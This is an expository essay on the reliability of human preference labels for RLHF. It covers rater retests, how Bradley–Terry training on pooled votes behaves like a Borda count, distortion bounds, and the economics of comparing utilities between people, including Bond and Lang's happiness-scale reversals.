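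Raters who disagree with each other aren't necessarily answering at random, since each may still rate consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale. Each saw three pairs again later in the session, with the answers swapped. When rating similarity of meaning, they repeated their exact rating in 19 of 24 cases and were never off by more than one point, but agreement between raters was low, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.33 (on the same scale as κ). When rating similarity of form, such as layout and wording, they repeated themselves about as often (18 of 24) but agreed with each other much more, with an α of 0.61.

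A reward model can also match an expert's choices more often than two experts match each other's. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that two experts comparing the same pair of research reports agreed 71.4% of the time, and calls this a practical upper bound for a model trained on their choices. The true limit is probably higher. If each expert independently takes the majority view 83% of the time, two experts will agree about 72% of the time, but a model that always takes the majority view will match an expert 83% of the time.

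A reliable label can still measure the wrong thing. A rater who never checks doses may always prefer the more fluent of two medical answers, even when it recommends a dangerous amount. A retest would show perfect reliability, but the label measures fluency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give a less obvious example in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could give the same answers a week later, so a retest wouldn't reveal that they are answering different questions.

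### Choosing again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study from October, includes a small retest on chatbot answers. The participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on personal details from the participant's history and the other didn't. Participants could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or say the two were about the same. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices:

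| First judgment | Same side the second time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Stronger preferences were more likely to last until the retest, as expected if the grades measure strength. But the 15-point difference could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 11 and would be larger after allowing for the small number of raters. The researchers also chose pairs whose answers differed substantially, so preferences might be less stable for ordinary pairs.

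The repeat rate of 58.6% is higher than the 41% expected from someone who picked the original side by chance. The chance rate is below 50% because participants could also call a pair about the same, as they did for 18% of pairs in the main data. The 41% figure assumes that random answers would include the same share of ties.

Because of the low repeat rate, the researchers used only the "much better" judgments to develop and test their reward model. This choice is questionable because a rater with a weak preference should sometimes switch sides, and the Bradley–Terry model turns this switching into a small reward gap. Without the slight preferences, a reward model has less evidence about which differences are small.

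The retest also measured only direction. A participant who first called an answer much better and later called it slightly better still counted as consistent. Raters can repeat a direction much more often than a grade. In the ordered logit model with thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 and a gap of 2, if the noise were fresh each time, two judgments would favour the same output about two thirds of the time but have the same grade only a quarter of the time. A single rater would probably be more consistent than that, because some of the noise in the model represents lasting differences between raters.

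The similarity study did test exact grades, and raters repeated their overall similarity rating in 16 of 24 cases. But they had first seen each pair less than an hour earlier, and judging how alike two answers are may be easier than judging how much better one is.

Retesting after a longer interval can show changes that a single session doesn't. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled contrasting phrases in research papers, including whether they found them annoying. On 80 hidden repeats, one kept the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. But the second person's share of "annoying" labels for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. One possible explanation, suggested in *You are an expert annotator* (2024), is that a rater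 adjusts what a given part of the scale means after seeing more examples.

### Does a strong grade predict another rater's choice?

The HelpSteer3 audit in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* relied on a held-back rater instead of a second session. The advantage of 3.65 percentage points that it found for strong judgments comes from cases in which the other raters all agreed:

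| Average strength among the other raters | Held-back judgments | Held-back rater agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The lower two rows contain 3,929 judgments without an exception, which looks more like the result of a filter than of human agreement. NVIDIA filtered HelpSteer2 so that no pair's remaining labels span more than two grades. If it filtered HelpSteer3 the same way, then once one rater has given a 2 in favour of an output, no remaining rater can favour the other output, because even a −1 would be three grades away. Disagreement could remain only where the other raters had all said "slightly better". The filter alone could then account for the whole 3.65 points, and the audit would be much weaker evidence that strength predicts agreement.

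Even at face value, the result doesn't show that the grades are equally spaced, as the paper warns. Agreement is 100% in both of the stronger groups, so the test can't distinguish a 2 from a 3. A stronger grade might reflect a larger difference in value or less noise around the same difference, and the audit can't tell which because it observes neither the true difference nor the true noise. It also counts only cases in which the other raters agreed, which leaves out many of the contested pairs.

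### Ratings out of 100

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which the same person had given the same answer to the same prompt, from the same model, scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference in these cases was 35 points. One rater gave a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave an accurate explanation of geocaching rules scores of 89 and 15.

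They classified 25 of the 44 cases as ratings with no underlying preference, 14 as preferences that the rater made up on the spot, 4 as confusion about the task and 1 as a real but unsettled view. In one example of a made-up preference, a rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on the other. The answer could seem balanced one day and evasive another.

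All 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar exchanges fell into the first group. But Ghafouri and colleagues put cases in that group partly because they couldn't imagine a stable preference about such content, so this pattern mostly follows from their criteria. Because they selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent, the cases show how far apart two ratings of one answer can be, but not how often such differences occur.

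The paper's overall rates for PRISM don't answer that question either. The main text reports 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 20%. An appendix that uses the same threshold for prompt similarity reports 24,138 out of 43,933, or 55%. Neither count requires the two answers to be the same, and a rater who gives different scores to different answers to the same prompt is doing the job properly. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical answers.

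The second dataset is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harm of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Raters never saw a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm ratings | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
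| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One rater scored the two reactor prompts at 100 and 0. But the prompts may not seem equivalent to a reader without technical knowledge, since one mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximizing power output. Raters on average scored the alarm prompt as 15 points more harmful, which suggests that many saw a difference in meaning. The app prompts are better evidence of instability, because their averages are almost the same, yet more than a fifth of raters scored them over 30 points apart.

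### Should developers drop inconsistent raters?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. For this result, they measured inconsistency from the variance of each rater's scores rather than from repeated questions. For each rater and type of harm, they divided the variance of the rater's scores on prompts of that type by the variance expected from a random set of that rater's scores.

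This measure can penalise careful raters. Suppose one rater scores five privacy prompts at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 because the prompts differ in severity, while another scores all five at 100. If the two raters' other scores are equally spread out, the first rater seems less consistent, even if they would repeat every score exactly. Dropping such raters would remove the people who make the finest distinctions, which a measure of strength needs.

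The filter also favors raters who see more harm. Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the rest. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that amount, though Ghafouri and colleagues describe the full 13 points as the shift that filtering causes.

The 18.6% is also hard to reproduce. In the appendix's simulation of five-rater panels, using only the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half reversed 11. These total 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine both filters. The simulation also had no random half for comparison, although small panels will reverse some close verdicts by chance.

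Some disagreement reflects real differences between people. Li and colleagues found that raters' education and experience of toxic content helped explain how harmful they considered a prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predicted inconsistency, so a developer couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent raters in advance. They leave open whether filtering or weighting raters would improve a reward model.

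They also discuss the objection that a richer noise model could handle unreliable raters without excluding anyone. They reply that different failures need different remedies. More data won't reveal a preference that doesn't exist, and sensitivity to wording calls for a better question. Inattention could also explain the inconsistencies, but they report that these remain among raters who pass attention checks.

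Measuring reliability costs less than improving it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They estimate this would add $250 to a $5,000 project. If a rater matches their earlier choice on 75% of 20 repeats, that rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. This is precise enough to identify most raters who click at random, but not to rank the careful ones.

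### How the scale shapes the answer

More grades let raters express more, but only if they can use them consistently. In 2000 the psychologists Carolyn Preston and Andrew Colman had people rate shops and restaurants on scales with 2 to 11 points and on one with 101. Scales with two to four points did poorly on several measures of reliability and validity. Results improved up to about seven points, and retest reliability tended to fall beyond ten. Given these results, HelpSteer's six grades look reasonable and a 100-point scale looks too fine.

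Raters also differ in how they use a scale. Those with an extreme response style favour the ends, and those with a middle response style avoid them. Both habits can make a rater look reliable. For example, someone who never goes beyond "slightly better" will give the same strength again whenever they prefer the same output again. Measures such as κ correct for some of this, but James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that uneven use of the labels also affects estimates of reliability.

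A developer can correct some habits afterwards. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of language models for harms to disabled people, four raters had median harm ratings that ranged from 2 to 4. Yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Subtracting each rater's average would remove most of such a difference. It can't help with a rater who gives the top grade to both a moderate and a severe difference, because the labels no longer contain the distinction. (Whether the same grade represents the same value for two people is a separate problem.)

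Raters may also favour an output because of its position, which could explain the slight lean towards the second output in HelpSteer2. A retest that keeps the order fixed can't detect this bias, since a rater who always picks the second output will be perfectly consistent. The similarity study avoided this problem by swapping the answers. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) instead estimates how much each position changes human ratings and adjusts the ratings collected without a random order. Randomising the order adds no work and doesn't depend on the estimate being right.

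Ratings and comparisons can also give different results for the same outputs. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that the two formats could give contradictory preferences for about 60% of feedback, partly because of ties. Human raters called 30.9% of pairs equal when they compared the outputs directly, but gave equal scores to 40.8% when they scored the outputs separately. In HelpSteer2, by contrast, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA found a correlation of 0.90 between differences in helpfulness scores and stated preferences. They had already removed the labels that disagreed most, so unfiltered judgments would probably match less well.

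### Best–worst scaling

Another way to avoid habits in using a scale is to drop the scale. In best–worst scaling, a rater sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If the items are A, B, C and D and the rater picks A as best and D as worst, this settles five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only B against C. An item's score is

$$s = \frac{\text{times picked as best}-\text{times picked as worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

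which runs from −1 to 1.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best–worst scaling with a rating scale for measuring how positive or negative words and phrases are. They split the raters' answers at random into two halves, computed scores from each half and correlated them. With the full data, the correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. By the standard formula for how reliability grows with more answers, the rating scale would need about 2.6 times as many answers to reach 0.98. However, each best–worst answer requires reading four items and making two choices, so less time is saved than this ratio suggests, and the saving could disappear with long chatbot responses.

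Split-half reliability shows whether another set of answers would produce the same scores. Unlike a retest, it doesn't show whether individual raters change their minds. *Word Affect Intensities* (2017) explains why this is the right test for best–worst scaling. When two items are close, raters should disagree about which is more extreme, because that disagreement gives the items similar scores. The same reasoning applies to the slight preferences that changed sides in the ChatGPT retest.

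In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) used the method to measure how intensely sentences in chatbot outputs praise the user. Two of them judged the sentences independently and reached a weighted κ of 0.75, but they had designed the scheme themselves, and outsiders may agree less. Two experienced teachers judged a separate question, whether praise was excessive, and their agreement with the research team averaged 0.45, compared with 0.74 within the team.

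Best–worst scaling makes an ordering more reliable but doesn't directly measure the size of the differences. A misspelt answer and an answer with a dangerous dose both score −1 if each is always the worst in its set of four. Putting both in one set would show which is worse, but not by how much.

### Can training make raters more consistent?

Clearer instructions seem to help raters agree with each other, but it is less clear that they make each rater more consistent. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) asked professional translators to score translations from 0 to 100. Their new version of the task added a tutorial, steps of five points and a description of what each range of scores means. The average difference between two translators' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. The average difference between one translator's two scores for the same translation fell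 only from 5.9 to 5.5, which is within the margin of error.

In a larger test of the new version, showing three translations at once instead of one cut the difference between translators' scores from 20.0 to 17.0 points and the time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds. It didn't reduce the difference between a translator's own repeat scores, which was 9.7 points with one translation and 10.5 with three.

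Rewording the guidelines can also lower agreement between raters. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which paraphrasing them reduced κ from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the raters confirmed that the task was the same.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people choose the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid, then compared pairs of short routes. One preference model assumes that people prefer the route that earns more points, and another that they prefer the route with better decisions, measured by how far each decision falls short of the best possible play. The two can conflict when a vehicle picks up a coin by driving away from a much larger reward.

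When the display showed each route's points or its shortfall, people's choices moved clearly towards the matching model. Training people to calculate the points or shortfall themselves also worked for both models, with ten people in each group. Other participants received the same training and then judged routes in a different game, where it worked only for the points model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating the shortfall was too tiring.

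Changing only the question had a smaller effect. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards the points model, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage choices that fit a third preference model significantly moved them towards the decision-quality model instead.

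These results give some support to the view that unreliable labels are partly a design problem. A developer could similarly use examples of spelling slips and dosing errors to teach raters what counts as "much better". But participants in the game knew exactly how many points everything was worth, and chatbot answers have no such rules. The developer would have to decide how much worse a dosing error is than a spelling slip, so consistent grades might reflect the training more than the raters' own preferences.

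Choices that fitted a model more closely also didn't always lead to better learning. In most comparisons, the algorithm learned a better reward function from the participants whose choices the researchers had influenced. But when participants trained on the points model judged routes in the same game, the algorithm learned worse rewards from them than from the untrained group, even though their choices fitted that model much more closely.

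## Pooled raters: when a majority outweighs a stronger minority

Even raters who never contradict themselves will disagree with each other, and a developer who trains one reward model has to combine their judgments. Suppose that the gap between two outputs is +2 for 60% of raters, who favour the first output, and −4 for the other 40%, who favour the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a majority rater picks the first output 88.1% of the time and a minority rater picks it 1.8% of the time. The first output's share of the pooled choices is

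$$0.6\times 0.881 + 0.4\times 0.018 = 0.536$$

which gives a fitted gap of log(0.536/0.464), or +0.14. But the average gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4, or −0.4. The reward model favours the first output, although the second has the higher average value.

The minority's stronger preference has little effect on the vote because each rater casts only one vote. Doubling the minority's gap from −2 to −4 only lowers their chance of picking the first output from 11.9% to 1.8%. If their gap were −40, the average gap would fall to −14.8, but the first output would still get 52.8% of the votes.

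### Pooled training as a voting rule

An output's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other outputs. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that Bradley–Terry training on pooled choices ranks outputs by their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and a score for each output that can be fitted independently of the others.

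Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training stops changing an output's score r(y) once its predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents z, equals its actual one:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so the output with the higher Borda count has the higher score.

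With two outputs, the Borda count is the vote share, but with three it can rank one output above another that most raters prefer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a joke about religion to a bland answer, and 40% prefer the bland answer. If raters always choose the output they prefer, the fitted gap is 0.41 in favour of the joke. Now add a copy of the bland answer with a spelling slip. Everyone prefers the original to the copy, but the 40% still prefer the copy to the joke. The joke wins 60% of the time against each of the other outputs, so its Borda count is 60%. The bland answer wins 40% of the time against the joke and always against the copy, so its Borda count is the average, 70%. No rater has changed their preference between the joke and the bland answer, but the fitted gap is now 0.31 in favour of the bland answer.

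The Borda count measures a kind of strength here, since the minority ranked two outputs above the joke instead of one. But the number of outputs ranked between two others is a poor measure of how much better one is than the other. Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates are especially common among language-model outputs, which often express the same answer in many ways.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm to a minority with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that including this information makes the chatbot 1 unit less valuable to 80% of users and 20 units more valuable to the other 20%. The average gain is 3.2, but if everyone votes for what they prefer, the fitted gap is −1.4 and the chatbot learns to leave the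 information out.

Pooling doesn't always distort the order. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that pooled training ranks outputs by average value if raters' deviations from that average are independent and have the same distribution for every output, and if small differences do occur. Personal taste in wording might come close to meeting these conditions. The joke and the Pell Grant clearly don't, because they divide people far more than the alternatives do.

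### How much value the votes can lose

A better algorithm can't recover the average from the same votes alone. The first output would also win 53.6% of the time if every rater had a gap of +0.14, and in that case it would be better on average. With one anonymous choice per rater, the two populations produce identical data.

A second judgment from each rater would distinguish the divided population from the uniform one. If the noise in each judgment is independent, raters would repeat their choice 86% of the time in the divided population and 50% of the time in the uniform one. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole mix of preferences, under certain conditions on how preferences vary.

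*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much value can be lost because of the missing information. It gives each output a value between 0 and 1 for each person. A method's distortion is the highest average value any policy could achieve divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half the average value that was possible.

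The bounds depend on how consistently people choose. Let η be the Bradley–Terry gap for a person who values one output at 1 and the other at 0. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many outputs. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, pooled Bradley–Terry training has a distortion of at most the square of this:

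| η | Chance of choosing the output worth 1 | Lower bound for any method | Upper bound for pooled Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The bounds get worse as people become more consistent, because consistent choices reveal less about the strength of their preferences. Gölz and colleagues prove the lower bound with a population that splits evenly on every pair. With η at 10, for instance, 4.8% of people might value one special output at 1 and every other output at 0, while the other 95.2% value the special output at 0 and every other output at 0.01. The minority nearly always choose the special output and the majority lean very slightly against it, so the votes split 50–50. The votes therefore can't identify the special output, even though its average value is five times that of any other.

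With a limit on drift, RLHF can do much worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially with η. Nash learning from human feedback avoids this exponential growth and exactly matches the lower bound. It skips the reward model and looks for a policy that no rival policy would beat in a majority of comparisons. But with only two outputs and no limit on drift, it always produces the one that wins 53.6% of the votes, despite the minority's gap of −4.

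These are worst cases, and the ratio may be much lower in real populations. If η is 4 and each person's less preferred output is worth 0 to them, the first output in the 60–40 example has an average value of 0.3 and the second 0.4. Choosing the first gives a ratio of 1.33, well below the bound of 2.07 for that η.

### Can one person's strength be compared with another's?

The average of −0.4 treats a gap of −4 as a preference twice as strong as a gap of +2. But a Bradley–Terry gap also depends on noise, so the minority might choose more consistently without caring more. If the majority's judgments are twice as noisy as the minority's, both groups' preferences are equally strong, at 4 units, and the average becomes +0.8 in favour of the first output. Gölz and colleagues rule this out by giving everyone the same η.

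The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) denied that any evidence could show whether one person gets more satisfaction than another. We can find out which of two things a man prefers by asking him or watching what he chooses. But asking him and his neighbour won't tell us whether he gets more satisfaction from his income than his neighbour gets from a larger one, since each can only report on his own mind. Robbins added that a blood test would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". The same objection applies to response times, which Echenique and colleagues use to estimate the average gap.

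Robbins accepted treating people as equally capable of satisfaction as a convenient or ethical assumption, but objected to presenting it as science. He didn't conclude that people should stop making comparisons, and according to Mises Wire, an article he published in 1938 didn't dismiss comparisons between people as meaningless. He also argued that even if economists could show that a policy increased total satisfaction, it wouldn't follow that anyone ought to adopt it.

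His scepticism seems too strong for extreme cases. Hardly anyone doubts that a fatal overdose harms a patient more than a spelling mistake annoys a reader. His scepticism is much more plausible when comparing a gap of 2 with a gap of 4.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) justifies using weighted sums of people's utilities by citing a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person, and society as a whole, values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. It also assumes that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. Under these assumptions, society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant.

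The second assumption means that society's utility depends only on the list of individual utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each person the average of their utilities for those outcomes, and it must give society the average of its utilities for them too. A function that always preserves averages in this way has to be linear, so society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

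Harsanyi read this as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that society should maximise total well-being. Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that the utilities in the theorem describe choices between gambles and may not measure well-being. Suppose three outputs give a rater well-being of 1, 4 and 9. She dislikes risk enough to be indifferent between the middle output and a coin toss between the other two. Utilities that describe her choices must then be equally spaced, such as 1, 2 and 3. The theorem concerns sums of these utilities, and showing that society should add them up instead of 1, 4 and 9 takes a further argument.

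The theorem also doesn't specify how much weight each rater gets, so anyone using it to choose between the outputs has to decide that separately. In the 60–40 example, the first output wins if each majority rater gets more than 4/3 the weight of each minority rater. At exactly 4/3 the outputs tie, and below that the second wins.

### Which comparisons allow which rules

In 1970 Sen proposed studying rules that turn a table of numbers, one for each person and each option, into a social ranking. Two tables that contain the same meaningful information must give the same ranking. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) surveys the results. If the numbers show only how each person orders the options, a rule can't use sums, and Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider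 richer information about well-being the most promising way out of that theorem.

Different rules need different information. Suppose each majority rater values the two outputs at 6 and 4, and each minority rater values them at 1 and 5, which gives the same gaps of +2 and −4. Compare adding up the values with a rule that picks the output whose worst-off person does best:

| Change to the values | Highest average | Best for the worst-off |
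|---|---|---|
| None | Second (4.4 to 4.0) | Second (4 to 1) |
| Add 10 to the minority's | Second (8.4 to 8.0) | First (6 to 4) |
| Double the majority's | First (7.6 to 6.8) | Second (5 to 1) |
| Square everyone's | First (22.0 to 19.6) | Second (16 to 1) |

Adding 10 to the minority's values never affects which output has the higher average, because it raises both outputs equally. Averages therefore don't require a common zero, but they do require a common unit, which doubling one group's values destroys. The worst-off rule needs comparable levels, meaning that we can tell who is worse off than whom. Squaring all these positive values preserves that order, so it can't change the rule's choice. (Rescaling one group can: multiplying the minority's values by 10 would make the majority the worst-off under both outputs, and the first would win.)

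### Normalising is a moral choice

The usual way to create a common unit is to rescale each person's ratings. Suppose one rater uses the full range from 0 to 100 and gives output A 90 and output B 50. Another uses only the range from 40 to 60 and gives A 40 and B 60. The raw totals favour A by 130 to 110. If the developer rescales both ranges to run from 0 to 1, the first rater's scores become 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, and the second rater's become 0 and 1. The totals now favour B by 1.5 to 0.9.

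Which total is better depends partly on why the second rater stays between 40 and 60. If the rater avoids the ends of the scale only out of habit, stretching the range corrects for that. But if the rater finds all the outputs about equally good, stretching inflates a mild preference until it outweighs a stronger one. Surveys of how people use scales can help distinguish the two explanations.

Developers who agree on every fact about the two raters, including their habits, could still choose different outputs. One might stretch the ranges, even for a rater known to have mild preferences, because they believe everyone deserves an equal say. Another might keep the raw totals because they believe people with more at stake should count for more.

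D'Aspremont and Gevers call the sum of stretched scores relative utilitarianism. They cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's objection that adding an option everyone considers the worst can change which option comes first. Suppose both raters now see a third output and give it 0. The second rater's range becomes 0 to 60, so that rater's stretched score for A rises from 0 to 0.67, while B's stays at 1. The totals are now 1.57 for A and 1.5 for B, so adding an output that nobody would choose has reversed the decision.

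Dividing money values by their standard deviation and giving everyone the same number of points are also choices of this kind. Counting one vote per rater is another, because it gives mild and strong preferences the same weight.

### Should alignment maximise summed strength at all?

Some people would object to summing raters' gaps even with a perfect common unit, because one person with a strong enough preference can outweigh any number of others. For example, a single rater with a gap of −1,000 outweighs 499 raters with gaps of +2. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who criticise the Borda count for neglecting low-income students, also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

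A sum also ignores how value is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare an output worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but multiplying people's values instead of adding them favours the first output (2 × 2 against 3 × 1). Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose, or how to protect whoever does worst.

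Most of these alternatives also need information about preference strength, so they do little to defend pooled votes. Limiting harm, for example, requires measuring it. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person can't support a rule that favours broad approval over polarising outputs, because indifferent raters and evenly divided raters produce the same results.

The best argument for ignoring strength of preference is that people can exaggerate it. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a rule that asks only which side each person favors on each question, then decides by a vote such as majority rule. In their model, nobody can gain by misreporting. The drawback for the developer is that a majority at +2 would always beat a minority at −4.

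A more basic objection is that preferences may be the wrong thing to add up. D'Aspremont and Gevers describe Sen's later view that society should focus on what people are able to do and be, rather than on their satisfaction. On this view, a student's access to information about paying for college might matter however strongly other users dislike reading it. Some disagreements also come from factual mistakes rather than different values. If 60% of raters prefer the answer with the dangerous dose because they don't know it is dangerous, the developer should correct their mistake, since adding up their preferences more accurately wouldn't help.

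### When raters don't have to be combined

If a chatbot can give different people different outputs, the 60% can have the first and the 40% the second. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that learns from one comparison per user and matches the best possible distortion bound for every group at once, even when groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person and measuring value with held-out ratings. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with one policy for everyone. The method still adds up values within each group, so it reduces the comparability problem but doesn't remove it. It also can't help when one decision affects everybody.

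The problem doesn't arise if, as Whitfill and Slocum assume, the target is one developer's preference and raters only stand in for that developer. The two groups in the 60–40 example would then disagree about what the developer wants, and the developer could say which group is right, so no one would have to decide whose satisfaction counts for more. Gölz and colleagues note that, under the Bradley–Terry model, many repeated choices by one person recover that person's utilities up to a constant, which gives a distortion of 1. This still requires the noise to be the same for every pair, which isn't true of the spelling slip and the dangerous dose.

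Even one developer can create a similar conflict by pooling labels that follow different instructions. Anthropic asked raters to judge some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set and on both combined, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7%, and the combined model 25.1%.

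They then trained a reward model on both sets to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the low end of that range. This cut the rate to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary combined model. A developer who knows which instruction each rater followed could instead train two reward models and decide directly how much helpfulness to give up to avoid a given harm.

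## Happiness surveys: does one person's seven equal another's?

For decades, governments and researchers have asked people how satisfied they are with their lives, often on a scale from 0 to 10, and averaged the answers. The averages make sense only if every step on the scale stands for the same amount of satisfaction. Comparing people also requires them to use the scale in the same way. Graded labels for chatbot outputs rely on the same two assumptions, which economists have debated for much longer than AI developers have.

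### Stretching the scale until the result reverses

If happiness ratings show only order, squaring every rating loses no information. But squaring can change which of two groups has the higher average, as it did for the two outputs in the 60–40 example.

A further problem is that surveys with only a few answers don't reveal each person's level of happiness. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that such surveys can almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average. Their model resembles the ordered logit model for graded labels. Each person has a level of happiness, h, and two thresholds separate "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". We can set the thresholds at 0 and 1. If h is normally distributed in each group, the shares of the three answers determine the group's mean and spread of h.

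In the paper's empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) apply this to Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment that offered families in public housing vouchers to move to areas with less poverty:

| | Control group | Voucher group |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 24.2% | 26.2% |
| Pretty happy | 47.0% | 56.4% |
| Not too happy | 28.8% | 17.4% |
| Mean of h | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation of h | 0.79 | 0.63 |
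| Mean of e^(2h) | 8.6 | 7.4 |

The voucher group seems happier. But e^(2h) puts people in the same order as h and fits the same answers, while stretching the differences at the top of the scale. Happiness varies more in the control group, so more of its members are far up the scale, and its average overtakes the voucher group's. For a group with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

$$\text{mean of } e^{ch} = e^{\,c\mu + c^2\sigma^2/2}$$

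so a larger spread counts for more as c grows. Here the order reverses once c is above 1.33. If the group with the higher mean also has the larger spread, stretching the bottom of the scale with −e^(−ch) reverses the order instead. Under the normal model, a ranking is safe from both only if the two spreads are exactly equal.

Bond and Lang worked out how much stretching it would take to change nine well-known findings. As a yardstick, they used the skew of American incomes and wealth, where the average lies above 74% and 80% of people respectively. These are the findings that compare two groups or track a trend:

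| Finding | End of the scale to stretch | Skew needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Housing vouchers made families happier | Top | Less than incomes |
| Married men are happier than single men | Top | Less than incomes |
| Americans didn't become happier as national income grew | Bottom | Less than incomes |
| Married people with children at home are less happy | Bottom | About the same as wealth |
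| American women's happiness fell relative to men's | Bottom | More than wealth |
| Disabled people are less happy | Top | Far more than wealth |
| Married women are happier than single women | Bottom | Far more than wealth |

Stretching the scale changed the other findings too. Nigeria could rank as the happiest or the least happy of 59 countries, depending on which end was stretched. Under the normal model, happiness over the life cycle is U-shaped in many European countries, but stretching changed the shape in some of them. A one-point rise in unemployment did 1.7 times as much harm as a one-point rise in inflation under the normal model, but the two did equal harm after a mild stretch of the top end.

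Some of these reversals are hard to believe. The one for married women requires a distribution so lopsided that about 99.9% of them are happier than the group's average. The voucher reversal is more plausible. Bond and Lang suggest that moving may have helped most families while a few lost a neighbourhood where they had been extremely happy.

### How much stretching is plausible?

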